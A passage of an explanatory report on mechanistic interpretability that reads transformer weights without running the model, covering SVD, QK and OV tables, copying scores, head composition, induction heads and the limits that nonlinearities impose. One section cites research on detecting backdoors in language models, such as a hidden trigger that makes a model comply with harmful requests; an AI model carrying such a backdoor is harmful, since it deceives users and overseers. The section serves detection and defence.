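# Reading neural network weights before running the model: singular vectors, input-output pathways and their limits

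## Weights, activations and what can be read before a model runs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called *weights* or parameters. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the input. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes on the way from an input to its output, so they change with every input. GPT-2, for example, is a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use heavily. Anyone can download the roughly 124 million weights of its smallest version as a file, but its activations exist only while the model processes a piece of text.

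Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse engineer the computations inside trained networks, have mostly studied activations, the intermediate numbers a model produces when it runs. They record these numbers over many texts and look for patterns. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), a paper on decomposing weights, identifies only a small amount of work that studies the weights more directly. In that work, researchers either factor weight matrices into simpler pieces or multiply them together along routes from input to output. They can start either kind of analysis before running the model.

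### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the architecture in a form that suits the study of weights, and this account follows it.

A tokeniser first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in GPT-2). The *embedding* matrix $W_E$ holds one column for each token. The column for the token at a given position starts that position's *residual stream*, a vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. In the smallest GPT-2 this vector has 768 entries. After the last layer, multiplying the vector by the *unembedding* matrix $W_U$ gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities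 for the next token. In GPT-2, $W_U$ is the transpose of $W_E$, so the two matrices contain the same numbers.

Between the two ends the smallest GPT-2 has twelve blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer.

The attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several *heads* (twelve, in this model) that work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. A head has four matrices, for queries, keys, values and output. With $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, the head computes

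$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j ,$$

where softmax turns the scores, after division by a constant, into the attention pattern $A_{ij}$: the share of its attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The four matrices enter only as two products. The *QK matrix*, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, scores how strongly one position attends to another. The *OV matrix*, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, fixes what the head writes once it attends somewhere. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate operations, so an analyst can ask where a head looks without asking what it copies from there.

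The MLP layer acts on each position separately. It computes $W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$, where $f$ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. The classic choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function. The layer's hidden vector has 3,072 entries, four times as many as the residual stream, and each entry is a *neuron*. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream each time a layer reads from it. Softmax, GELU and layer normalisation are the model's nonlinearities. The rest is matrix multiplication and addition, and constant offsets can go into the matrices if the vectors have an extra entry that always equals one.

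Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged axes. Rotating it, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect the 300th entry of the vector to mean anything, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead. These directions need not be perpendicular. A network can store more features (properties of the text that it represents) than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers call this *superposition*, and it remains a problem for any method that returns at most one direction per dimension.

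### Splitting a matrix into directions read and written

The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

Multiplying a vector $x$ by the matrix gives $Wx = \sum_i \sigma_i (v_i^\top x)\, u_i$. Each term computes how much of $x$ lies along $v_i$, scales that number by $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The $v_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $u_i$. The $\sigma_i$, called the *singular values*, are never negative, and in decreasing order they form the matrix's *spectrum*.

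The tutorial *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* builds the decomposition by searching for the vectors that $W$ stretches the most. Among all vectors of length one, the most stretched is $v_1$, its stretch is $\sigma_1$, and its output points along $u_1$. The next term comes from the same search among vectors perpendicular to $v_1$, and the process continues until $W$ sends every remaining vector to zero. The output directions are also perpendicular, although the search doesn't require it. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ were not perpendicular, tilting $v_1$ slightly towards or away from $v_2$ would produce a longer output, so $v_1$ would not be the most stretched vector.

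A small example has round numbers throughout:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 4 \\ 11 & 12 \end{pmatrix}
= 20 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}
+ 5 \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $\sigma_1 = 20$, with $v_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and $\sigma_2 = 5$, with $v_2 = (0.6, -0.8)$ and $u_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$. For the input $x = (1, 0)$, the strong term has $v_1 \cdot x = 0.8$, which $\sigma_1$ scales to 16, so its output is $16u_1 = (9.6, 12.8)$. The weak term has $v_2 \cdot x = 0.6$, which $\sigma_2$ scales to 3, so its output is $3u_2 = (2.4, -1.8)$. The two outputs add up to $(12, 11)$, the same result as multiplying $x$ by the matrix directly.

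The strong term alone is the best approximation to $W$ by any single read-and-write term (the Eckart–Young theorem), where "best" means the smallest sum of squared errors across the matrix entries. The squares of the four entries of $W$ add up to $425 = 20^2 + 5^2$, so the strong term accounts for 400/425, or 94%, of the total. But if the inputs the network receives lie along $v_2$, the strong term gives zero for them.

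The *rank* of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which is also the number of independent directions it can write. The example has rank two, and its strong term alone has rank one, since every output is then a multiple of $u_1$. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors. In the smallest GPT-2, an attention head's OV matrix is 768 by 768, with 589,824 entries, but it is the product of $W_V$, which maps 768 numbers to 64, and $W_O$, which maps those 64 back to 768. No OV matrix in GPT-2 can have a rank above 64, the head dimension, so at least 704 of this matrix's 768 singular values are zero regardless of the training data. The QK matrix has the same limit.

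The definition leaves two ambiguities. Flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves their product unchanged, so the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary. When two singular values are equal, rotating the two pairs of vectors together gives another valid SVD of the same matrix. When they are close but not equal, a little noise in the weights can heavily mix the two directions.

In this report, vectors are columns and matrices multiply them from the left, so $v_i$ is always the direction a matrix reads and $u_i$ the direction it writes. Papers differ on this. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025), for example, writes activations as rows and puts the matrix on the right, which swaps the roles of $u$ and $v$.

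*Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* describes an MLP neuron as having an input direction (its row of $W_{\text{in}}$) and an output direction (its column of $W_{\text{out}}$), which makes it similar to a pair of singular vectors. Unlike singular vectors, though, a neuron's two directions have a nonlinearity between them, and the directions of different neurons cannot all be perpendicular in a layer with four times as many neurons as dimensions.

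### Reading the program before running it

*Static analysis* of a network examines its weights and architecture without running it on an input. The term comes from software, where programmers check source code for faults before executing it. Beren Millidge and Sid Black drew the comparison in 2022, in work where they found recognisable groups of words behind many singular vectors of GPT-2's weights. Weights lack the names and comments found in source code, so the analyst's task seems closer to reverse engineering a compiled binary, the comparison Elhage and colleagues make for their own work.

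Millidge and Black claimed several advantages for analysing weights directly. The weights are known in advance and finite in number, whereas new inputs can keep producing new activations indefinitely. The analyst needs no dataset. The analysis usually takes little compute, since nobody has to run the model many times and store the results. They suggested that it might serve as a first line of defence against harmful behaviour, before a model receives any live input.

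Weights hold whatever the model has learned, including responses to inputs that nobody thought to test. The standard example is a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows how activation methods can miss one. The paper applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which recorded activations vary most, to a model trained to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The method separated triggered from ordinary prompts when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but failed when it included only 10. An auditor who does not know the trigger would normally have none.

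Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) make the same case for reading weights in *Weight Oracles*. They trained a language model to answer questions about the weights of tiny transformers, none of which had a backdoor. It flagged 94% of the transformers with one common kind of backdoor, but also 20% of the clean ones. Detection was worse when the trigger acted mostly through the MLP layer instead of attention. The result supports the idea that backdoors leave traces in weights, but the transformers had only about 2,000 parameters each, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone could find backdoors in a model large enough to be useful.

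Millidge and Black also conceded that weights describe the transformations a network could apply, but do not show which of them it will apply to a given token. They thought weights could probably reveal something about a network's average behaviour, but not necessarily about its extreme behaviour, which may matter most for safety.

A model's weights and architecture together determine its output for every possible input, but getting a particular output requires carrying out the computation, including the nonlinearities. In an earlier phase of their work, Kabra and colleagues gave their language model the weights of a tiny transformer and an input, and asked it for the output. When it had to work through a whole MLP layer in one go, its accuracy stuck at 45%, the same as if it had ignored the MLP weights. It reached 99% on unseen transformers only after they restricted it to the matrix multiplications,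 one at a time, and used ordinary code to apply the nonlinearities in between, which amounts to running the transformer.

### Three degrees of dependence on data

Few studies use weights alone from start to finish, and the step at which data come in determines what a finding can claim.

An analysis is *fully static* when both the components and their interpretation come from the weights. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) presents one such method, MAPS, which estimates a head's main operations from its parameters, without using any inputs. The researchers then ran the models to check these estimates and found that they correlated strongly with the heads' outputs.

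Other studies start with static components and use data to interpret or test them. Ahmad and colleagues compute the SVD of GPT-2's matrices from the weights, then use examples of a task to learn which singular directions the model needs for it. Zhong and Raghunathan take singular vectors of the difference between a model's weights before and after further training, then monitor how strongly the activations on incoming text align with them. In both studies, choosing different texts would not change the directions, but it might change the researchers' conclusions about how important each direction is.

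Finally there are *components learned from data*. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, give the main argument for them: a matrix has many possible decompositions, and the weights alone do not specify which one matches the mechanisms that the model uses. The example above already shows the problem. The same matrix also splits by columns,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 12 & 4 \\ 11 & 12 \end{pmatrix}
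= \begin{pmatrix} 12 \\ 11 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
+ \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 12 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and algebra gives no reason to think that this is less true to the network than the SVD. Suppose, though, that the network only ever meets the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The column split then needs one component for each input, where the SVD needs both components every time. Someone who knew the inputs would probably prefer the columns, and someone who had only the matrix could not know to.

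*Parameter decomposition* is a family of methods that turns this preference into a training objective. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three conditions for the components: they sum to the original weights, each is as simple as possible, and the network needs as few of them as possible on any example in the training data. The last condition makes the decomposition depend on data. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues compare their version to an SVD that can have more components than the rank of the matrix and that groups parts of the matrix by their effects later in the network, including the effects of nonlinearities.

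The method loses some of the coverage that makes weights attractive to study. The components still add up to the whole network, so the weights behind a backdoor are somewhere in the sum. But if the trigger never occurs in the data, requiring few components per example does nothing to separate those weights from the rest.

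## Writing a transformer as a sum of input-output pathways

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector is a sum, and so are the scores that the unembedding computes from it. Elhage and colleagues used this to rewrite small transformers as a sum of terms, one for each *pathway* from an input token to the output scores. Each term contains a product of weight matrices, which an analyst can multiply out and read without running the model. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021), which they credit, had already used the same expansion to prove a result about what deep attention networks can express.

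To make the algebra work, Elhage and colleagues trained *attention-only* transformers, which have no MLP layers, and ignored layer normalisation. The models had zero, one or two attention layers, typically with twelve heads per layer.

### One attention layer

Let $t_i$ be a vector with a one in the entry for the token at position $i$ and zeros everywhere else, so that $W_E t_i$ is that token's embedding. A transformer with no layers embeds the token and then unembeds it, which gives the scores $W_U W_E\, t_i$. The product $W_U W_E$ is a table with a column for each possible current token and a row for each possible next token. Since the scores depend only on the current token, the best the model can do is approximate *bigram* statistics, the log-probability of each next token given the current one.

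With one attention layer, and $h$ running over its heads, the vector at position $i$ becomes

$$x_i = W_E t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j ,$$

and multiplying by the unembedding gives the scores:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, \big(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\big)\, t_j .$$

The term $W_U W_E\, t_i$ is the *direct path*, which passes through no attention head. It can only affect bigram statistics, and in larger models it tends to represent the bigrams that more general rules don't cover, such as "Obama" following "Barack". In GPT-2, $W_U$ is the transpose of $W_E$, so $W_U W_E$ is symmetric and can raise "Obama" after "Barack" only by raising "Barack" after "Obama" equally. Other parts of the network have to produce any difference between the two orders.

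Each head contributes its attention pattern multiplied by the *OV table*, $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$. If the head attends fully to some source token, that token's column lists the change in the score of every possible next token. The attention scores have a table of their own. In a one-layer model they are

$$\text{score}_{ij} = t_i^\top \big(W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E\big)\, t_j ,$$

so the *QK table* in the brackets has an entry for every pair of present token and source token. (A few heads in these models attend mainly by position, and for those the analyst multiplies $W_{QK}$ by the position vectors instead of the embeddings.)

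Together, the two tables involve three tokens: a source token earlier in the text, the present token, and the next token, whose score changes. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a *skip-trigram* and write it "source … present → next". One of their examples is "Israel … K → nes", where "K" and "nes" begin the word "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. An analyst finds skip-trigrams by searching both tables for large entries that share a source token.

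### A head small enough to multiply out

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with the two-dimensional embeddings $A = (1,0)$, $B = (0,1)$ and $C = (1,1)$, and the unembedding is the transpose of the embedding. Give the only head the OV matrix $\mathrm{diag}(2,-1)$, which doubles whatever lies along the first axis and flips the sign of whatever lies along the second. Its OV table is

$$W_U W_{OV} W_E =
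\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
= \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & -1 & -1 \\ 2 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the columns are the source tokens A, B and C, and the rows are the next tokens in the same order. Attending to A raises A's score by 2, attending to B lowers B's by 1, and attending to C raises C's by 1. The table has nine entries but only rank two, because everything passes through two dimensions.

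The QK matrix in this example is $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, and we ignore the constant by which real models divide the scores. The attention score is then 3 when the present token is B or C and the source token is A or C, and 0 for every other pair.

Now let the text be "A B". At the second position, the head's attention scores are 3 for A and 0 for B, which softmax turns into 95% and 5% of its attention. The head therefore adds about $(1.91, -0.05, 1.86)$ to the output scores of A, B and C. The direct path adds $(0, 1, 1)$, the column for B in $W_U W_E$. The totals are about $(1.91, 0.95, 2.86)$, so the model predicts C. The skip-trigrams "A … B → A" and "A … B → C" have equal strength in the tables, but C wins because the direct path adds 1 to its score and nothing to A's.

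Of these numbers, only the 95% depends on the text. If the text is "A C B", the sources A and C both score 3, and A's share of the attention falls to 49% although no weight has changed. Softmax divides attention among the sources in the context, so a QK entry matters only relative to the entries for the other sources. Adding the same number to every entry in one present token's row would leave the attention unchanged, so entries for different present tokens aren't directly comparable. Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to normalise them.

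### What the tables contained

In their trained one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found that most heads used much of their capacity for copying. The OV table raised the score of the token the head attended to, and the QK table directed the head to tokens that could plausibly come next. Some of the copying handled differences in how the tokeniser splits a word. For example, "Ralph" may be a single token when a space precedes it, but two tokens, "R" and "alph", when there is no space. Some heads attended from a fragment like "R" back to " Ralph" and raised the score of "alph".

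"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also found mistakes that follow from the factored form. If one head raises "mind" in "keep … in mind" and "bay" in "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV column for "keep" contains both "mind" and "bay" and is the same whether the present token is "in" or "at". I think this is the best reason to read the tables, since a tester who saw the model favour "in bay" would have no obvious explanation. The paper did not measure how much such errors reduced the models' accuracy.

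With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues selected the examples they published, but they also released unselected lists of the largest entries. Small entries can mislead too, since a head may have no weight on a pair of tokens only because another head already handles that pair. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, because every step of the algorithm is clear but nobody could hold all of it in their head.

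### A single number for copying

Because the tables are too big to read, they wanted a statistic that would flag copying heads automatically, and they took it from the eigenvalues of the OV table. An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the *eigenvalue* is the scaling factor. For an OV table, an eigenvector is a weighted mixture of tokens. If its eigenvalue is positive, attending to that mixture raises the scores of the same mixture. The copying score adds up the eigenvalues and divides by the sum of their sizes:

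$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|} .$$

This measure is $1$ when all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive, $-1$ when they are all negative, and near zero for a random matrix, which has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. It can be computed without the enormous table, because $PQ$ and $QP$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues for any two matrices that can be multiplied both ways, so a 64-by-64 matrix is enough for a head with 64 dimensions. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying, which agreed with direct inspection of the tables.

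For the three-token head, the same shortcut gives the two-by-two matrix

$$W_{OV} W_E W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are $1+\sqrt7 \approx 3.65$ and $1-\sqrt7 \approx -1.65$. They add up to 2 and their sizes add up to 5.29, so the copying score is about 0.38. On a scale from $-1$ to 1 that looks like a weak copier. But the head copies A strongly and suppresses B, and no token in the vocabulary gets treatment that "weak copying" would describe well. Even C, which does raise its own score, raises A's by twice as much.

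A table can also have a perfect copying score without copying every token. The table $\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$ has eigenvalues 1 and 3, which give it a copying score of 1. Yet attending to its first token lowers that token's own score. Elhage and colleagues warn of such cases, which arise when the eigenvectors are not perpendicular. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying on average over the vocabulary. They treat the score as strong evidence of copying, but not proof. They also doubt that copying has one right definition. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy gender, number or tense from nearby words. This kind of copying helps with pronouns but need not reproduce any particular token.

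### Two layers: heads that read from other heads

With a second layer, a head can read what a head in the first layer wrote. Substituting the one-layer formula into itself gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{logits}_i = {} & W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_{h} \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j \\
& + \sum_{h_1, h_2} \sum_j \big(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\big)_{ij}\, W_U W^{h_2}_{OV} W^{h_1}_{OV} W_E\, t_j ,
\end{aligned}$$

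where $h$ runs over the heads of both layers, $h_1$ over the first layer only and $h_2$ over the second. The terms on the last line pass through two heads in turn. Each has an attention pattern, $A^{h_2} A^{h_1}$, and an OV matrix, $W^{h_2}_{OV} W^{h_1}_{OV}$, just as a real head does, so Elhage and colleagues call it a *virtual attention head*. Two heads that each attend to the previous token, for instance, form a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

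Virtual heads come from *V-composition*, in which the value matrix of the later head reads what the earlier head wrote. The other kinds of composition change where the later head looks. In *K-composition* the earlier head's output enters through the key matrix, and in *Q-composition* it enters through the query matrix. Neither kind appears as a separate term in the formula for the logits. They are inside $A^{h_2}$, and finding them requires a separate expansion of the attention score. Let $w_i$ be what the earlier head wrote at position $i$, and $r_i$ the rest of the stream there. The score of the later head is then exactly

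$$(r_i + w_i)^\top W_{QK} (r_j + w_j) = r_i^\top W_{QK} r_j + r_i^\top W_{QK} w_j + w_i^\top W_{QK} r_j + w_i^\top W_{QK} w_j .$$

The term with $w_j$ alone is K-composition, and the term with $w_i$ alone is Q-composition. In the last term, the earlier head acts on both the query and key sides.

To measure how strongly two heads compose, Elhage and colleagues multiply the later head's reading matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix and compare sizes. For K-composition the measure is

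$$C_K = \frac{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK} W^{h_1}_{OV} \rVert}{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK} \rVert\, \lVert W^{h_1}_{OV} \rVert} ,$$

where $\lVert W \rVert$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Q-composition uses the transpose of $W^{h_2}_{QK}$, and V-composition uses $W^{h_2}_{OV}$ in its place.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) explains the measure through singular vectors. $C^2$ is the average squared cosine of the angle between each direction the later head reads and each direction the earlier head writes, with each direction weighted by its share of its matrix's total squared singular values. It is zero when the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes, and it reaches 1 only when both matrices have rank one and their directions coincide. If the directions were random, $C^2$ would average exactly $1/d$ for a residual stream of $d$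 dimensions, so a chance-level $C$ in the smallest GPT-2 is about 0.036.

$C$ can be low even when one head reads exactly the directions another writes. If each head uses 64 equally strong directions and the two sets match completely, $C^2$ is only 1/64 and $C$ is 0.125, because $C$ is higher for connections concentrated in a few directions. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) instead compares the spaces two heads use and ignores singular values. This avoids giving lower scores to connections spread over many directions, but it counts a barely used direction as much as a strong one.

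### The induction head

Elhage and colleagues applied the measure to a two-layer model and found that most pairs of heads hardly composed. The main exception was K-composition between one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads. These second-layer heads were *induction heads*, which continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it.

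In the text "the green lamp … the green", the previous-token head at "lamp" attends to "green" and writes information about it into the residual stream. At the second "green", the induction head's query matches the key at "lamp", because that key contains the information the previous-token head wrote there. The induction head therefore attends to "lamp", and its OV matrix raises the score of "lamp" as the next token. No head in a one-layer model can do this, because no earlier layer has marked "lamp" as the token that followed "green".

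If the first-layer head attends only to the previous token, the K-composition term of the score is

$$t_i^\top \big( W_E^\top W^{h_2}_{QK} W^{h_1}_{OV} W_E \big)\, t_{j-1} .$$

The product in brackets is another token-by-token table, which compares the present token with the token *before* the source. For induction, this table must favour matching tokens, which means mostly positive eigenvalues, and the induction head's OV table must copy. When Elhage and colleagues plotted all the heads by their eigenvalue scores for these two properties, the induction heads were in the far corner, where both scores are high.

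They considered whether this was circular, since they had picked these heads for their large K-composition. I find their answer convincing. The composition measure is a norm, which doesn't depend on sign, so a large value gave no reason to expect positive eigenvalues in the matching table or copying in the OV table.

The composition norms and eigenvalues were computed from the weights, but the descriptions of what the heads attend to came from attention patterns recorded while the model processed the opening of the first Harry Potter book. In a harder test, the model was run on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though ordinary statistics about which words follow which are no help on random tokens. A later study, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, relied on run-time patterns from the start. It picked its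 two candidate heads by where they attended on a sentence that repeats the name "Dursley".

Elhage and colleagues also had to run the model to decide that they could ignore virtual heads. A virtual head is a term in an equation, so it has no single activation to delete. They instead recorded all the attention patterns, then ran the model again with those patterns fixed and every head's output removed from the residual stream, which left only the direct path. They saved the outputs the heads computed on this run and inserted them on the next, which added all the pathways through one head. Each further run added pathways one head longer, and the change in the model's loss measured their contribution. The virtual heads contributed little in this model, and the most important single-head pathways were those through second-layer heads.

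The published account of composition in this model was partly wrong. A bug in the linear algebra code reordered the matrices inside the norm, which preserves eigenvalues but can change the norm. The resulting measure happened to be high for induction and to filter out other kinds of composition, so composition in the model looked simpler than it was. The corrected results still show K-composition with the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction leaves the induction mechanism intact but weakens the claim that composition is nearly absent elsewhere in the model.

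### Composition in larger models

The composition measure can find a circuit in a two-layer model but may find nothing useful in a model with 144 heads and MLP layers between them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested it on the smallest GPT-2, using heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact. The task was to complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2, *mover heads* copy a name to the output, and *inhibition heads* make them less likely to copy the repeated name. They found the measure too noisy to reliably score pairs known to interact above random pairs.

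Splitting the earlier head's matrix by SVD and scoring each rank-one component separately worked much better. One component of an inhibition head composed with a mover head five standard deviations more strongly than the inhibition head's average component. These scores recovered much of the known circuit from weights alone. They also revealed four heads not previously linked to the mover head, though learning what those heads do still required running the model on text.

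Splitting the heads into components did not help with induction, because no single component stood out between GPT-2's previous-token head and an induction head. But Wang computed the measure for whole heads across the model and found that the same previous-token head had the highest K-composition with each of GPT-2's five induction heads. The two results are compatible if the signal between the heads is spread over many directions. That would make sense, because the previous-token head has to pass on *which* of some 50,000 tokens came before, whereas an inhibition head only has to indicate which of two names to avoid.

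Wang also grouped GPT-2's heads into communities by their composition scores. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads. Freezing the outputs of those 30 heads at their average values removed 94.7% of the model's advantage on repeated random tokens, against a median of 1.9% for random sets of heads matched by layer. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so the grouping, which used no data, also identified other heads that contribute. V-composition was significantly below chance for 65% of GPT-2's head pairs and above it for 25%. Pairs below chance outnumbered pairs above it in all seven models Wang examined, for reasons that remain unknown.

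Wang says these scores show which connections the model could use, not which ones it uses when it runs. Millidge and Black acknowledged the same limit for weights in general.

### How many pathways there are, and when the sum is exact

At each layer, a pathway either goes through one of the $H$ heads or skips the layer, so a model with $L$ layers has $(1+H)^L$ pathways. A model with two layers of twelve heads has $13^2 = 169$ pathways: the direct path, 24 pathways through one head, and 144 through two heads, called virtual heads. Twelve such layers, as in the smallest GPT-2, have $13^{12}$, or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$, pathways, and each has its own 50,000-by-50,000 table.

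Perhaps most of these pathways can be ignored. The number that pass through exactly $l$ heads is $\binom{L}{l} H^l$, so only 9,649 of GPT-2's pathways pass through two heads or fewer, while about three quarters pass through eleven or twelve. Dong and colleagues proved that in a network that has only attention layers and no way to skip them, the vectors at all positions become identical extremely fast as layers are added, at least when the weights are not too large. A long pathway is a deep network of this kind. Dong and colleagues concluded that attention networks which can skip layers rely heavily on short pathways, and their experiments supported this.

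The count also leaves out how the attention patterns are computed. In a two-layer model, the query side of a second-layer head has 13 routes back to the tokens and so does the key side, so each head's attention score is a sum of 169 terms. For a head in the twelfth layer, each side has $13^{11}$ routes. Even a short list of pathways to the output can therefore depend on attention patterns that no short calculation would explain.

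Even where the list is manageable, the sum is exact only under conditions that real models do not meet.

The pathways add up exactly to the model's output scores only if the attention patterns are held fixed. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining that the model runs twice on the same text, first to record the patterns and then with the recorded patterns in place. On the second run, the output scores are a linear function of the tokens. The tables can be computed from the weights, but the attention values that multiply them depend on the text.

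Writing a transformer as a sum of pathways requires layer normalisation to be absent or treated as fixed. Most of its operations are linear and can be merged into the neighbouring matrices, but it also divides each vector by its standard deviation, which varies with the input. This division rescales all pathways through a given normalisation at a given position by the same factor, so it doesn't change what a pathway reads or writes, but it makes the strengths of pathways through different layers hard to compare.

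The biggest omission is the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The expansion can cover pathways up to a neuron's input. $W_{\text{in}} W_E$ shows which tokens excite the neuron directly, and $W_{\text{in}} W^h_{OV} W_E$ shows which tokens excite it when head $h$ attends to them. The expansion can also cover pathways from the neuron's output, where $W_U W_{\text{out}}$ gives each neuron's direct effect on the output scores. But the neuron applies a nonlinearity between its input and output, so multiplying the matrices on both sides together would describe a network without that nonlinearity.

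## What nonlinearities and overlapping features hide from a factorisation

Multiplying the two weight matrices of an MLP layer together discards information they contain and can mislead an analyst. Four small invented examples, simple enough to check by hand, show how this happens and which losses a more careful reading could avoid.

### What ReLU hides from the matrices around it

The first network takes a single number $x$, passes it to two ReLU neurons, and adds up their outputs:

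$$W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A ReLU layer with input weights $1$ and $-1$ and output weights both equal to $1$ computes $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$. The product $W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}$ is $1 - 1 = 0$, so an analyst who ignores the ReLU would conclude that the layer always outputs zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that learned this arrangement when trained to compute absolute values.

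The second network comes from rotating the hidden layer of the first by 45°:

$$W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \sqrt2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The product is still zero, and each matrix still has the single singular value $\sqrt2$. The direction $W_{\text{in}}$ reads and the direction $W_{\text{out}}$ writes are also unchanged. But the only neuron with a nonzero output weight now has an input weight of zero, so the network outputs 0 for every $x$.

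The two networks differ only in the singular vectors on the hidden side. $W_{\text{in}}$ writes along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ in the first network and along $(1,0)$ in the second. This difference matters because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives the hidden layer fixed axes that the residual stream lacks. A full SVD of both matrices keeps this information, but an analyst loses it by looking only at the singular vectors on the residual-stream side, which are tempting to focus on because they can be translated into tokens. In a linear network, any invertible linear change to the hidden layer leaves the output unchanged if the next matrix undoes it. With ReLU, this is guaranteed only for reordering the neurons and multiplying them by positive numbers.

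The third example is a single neuron with two inputs and the weight matrix $(1 \;\; 1)$. With a bias of $-1$, it computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. If each input is 0 or 1, the output is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is logical AND. With no bias, the neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, which for the same inputs is their sum. The SVD of the weight matrix is the same in both cases.

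Appending the bias to the matrix as an extra column separates the two cases, but whether the neuron computes AND also depends on the range of its inputs. If the inputs are 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1, the neuron with the bias outputs 0, 9, 9 and 19 for the four combinations, which is nearly the sum of the inputs. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by building networks with bilinear layers, whose only nonlinearity is multiplication.

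### Three features in two dimensions

The fourth example has no nonlinearity at first. Suppose a network represents three features by unit vectors at 120° to one another in a plane:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = \big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad f_3 = \big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),$$

and a matrix reads each feature and writes it back along the same direction. The matrix is

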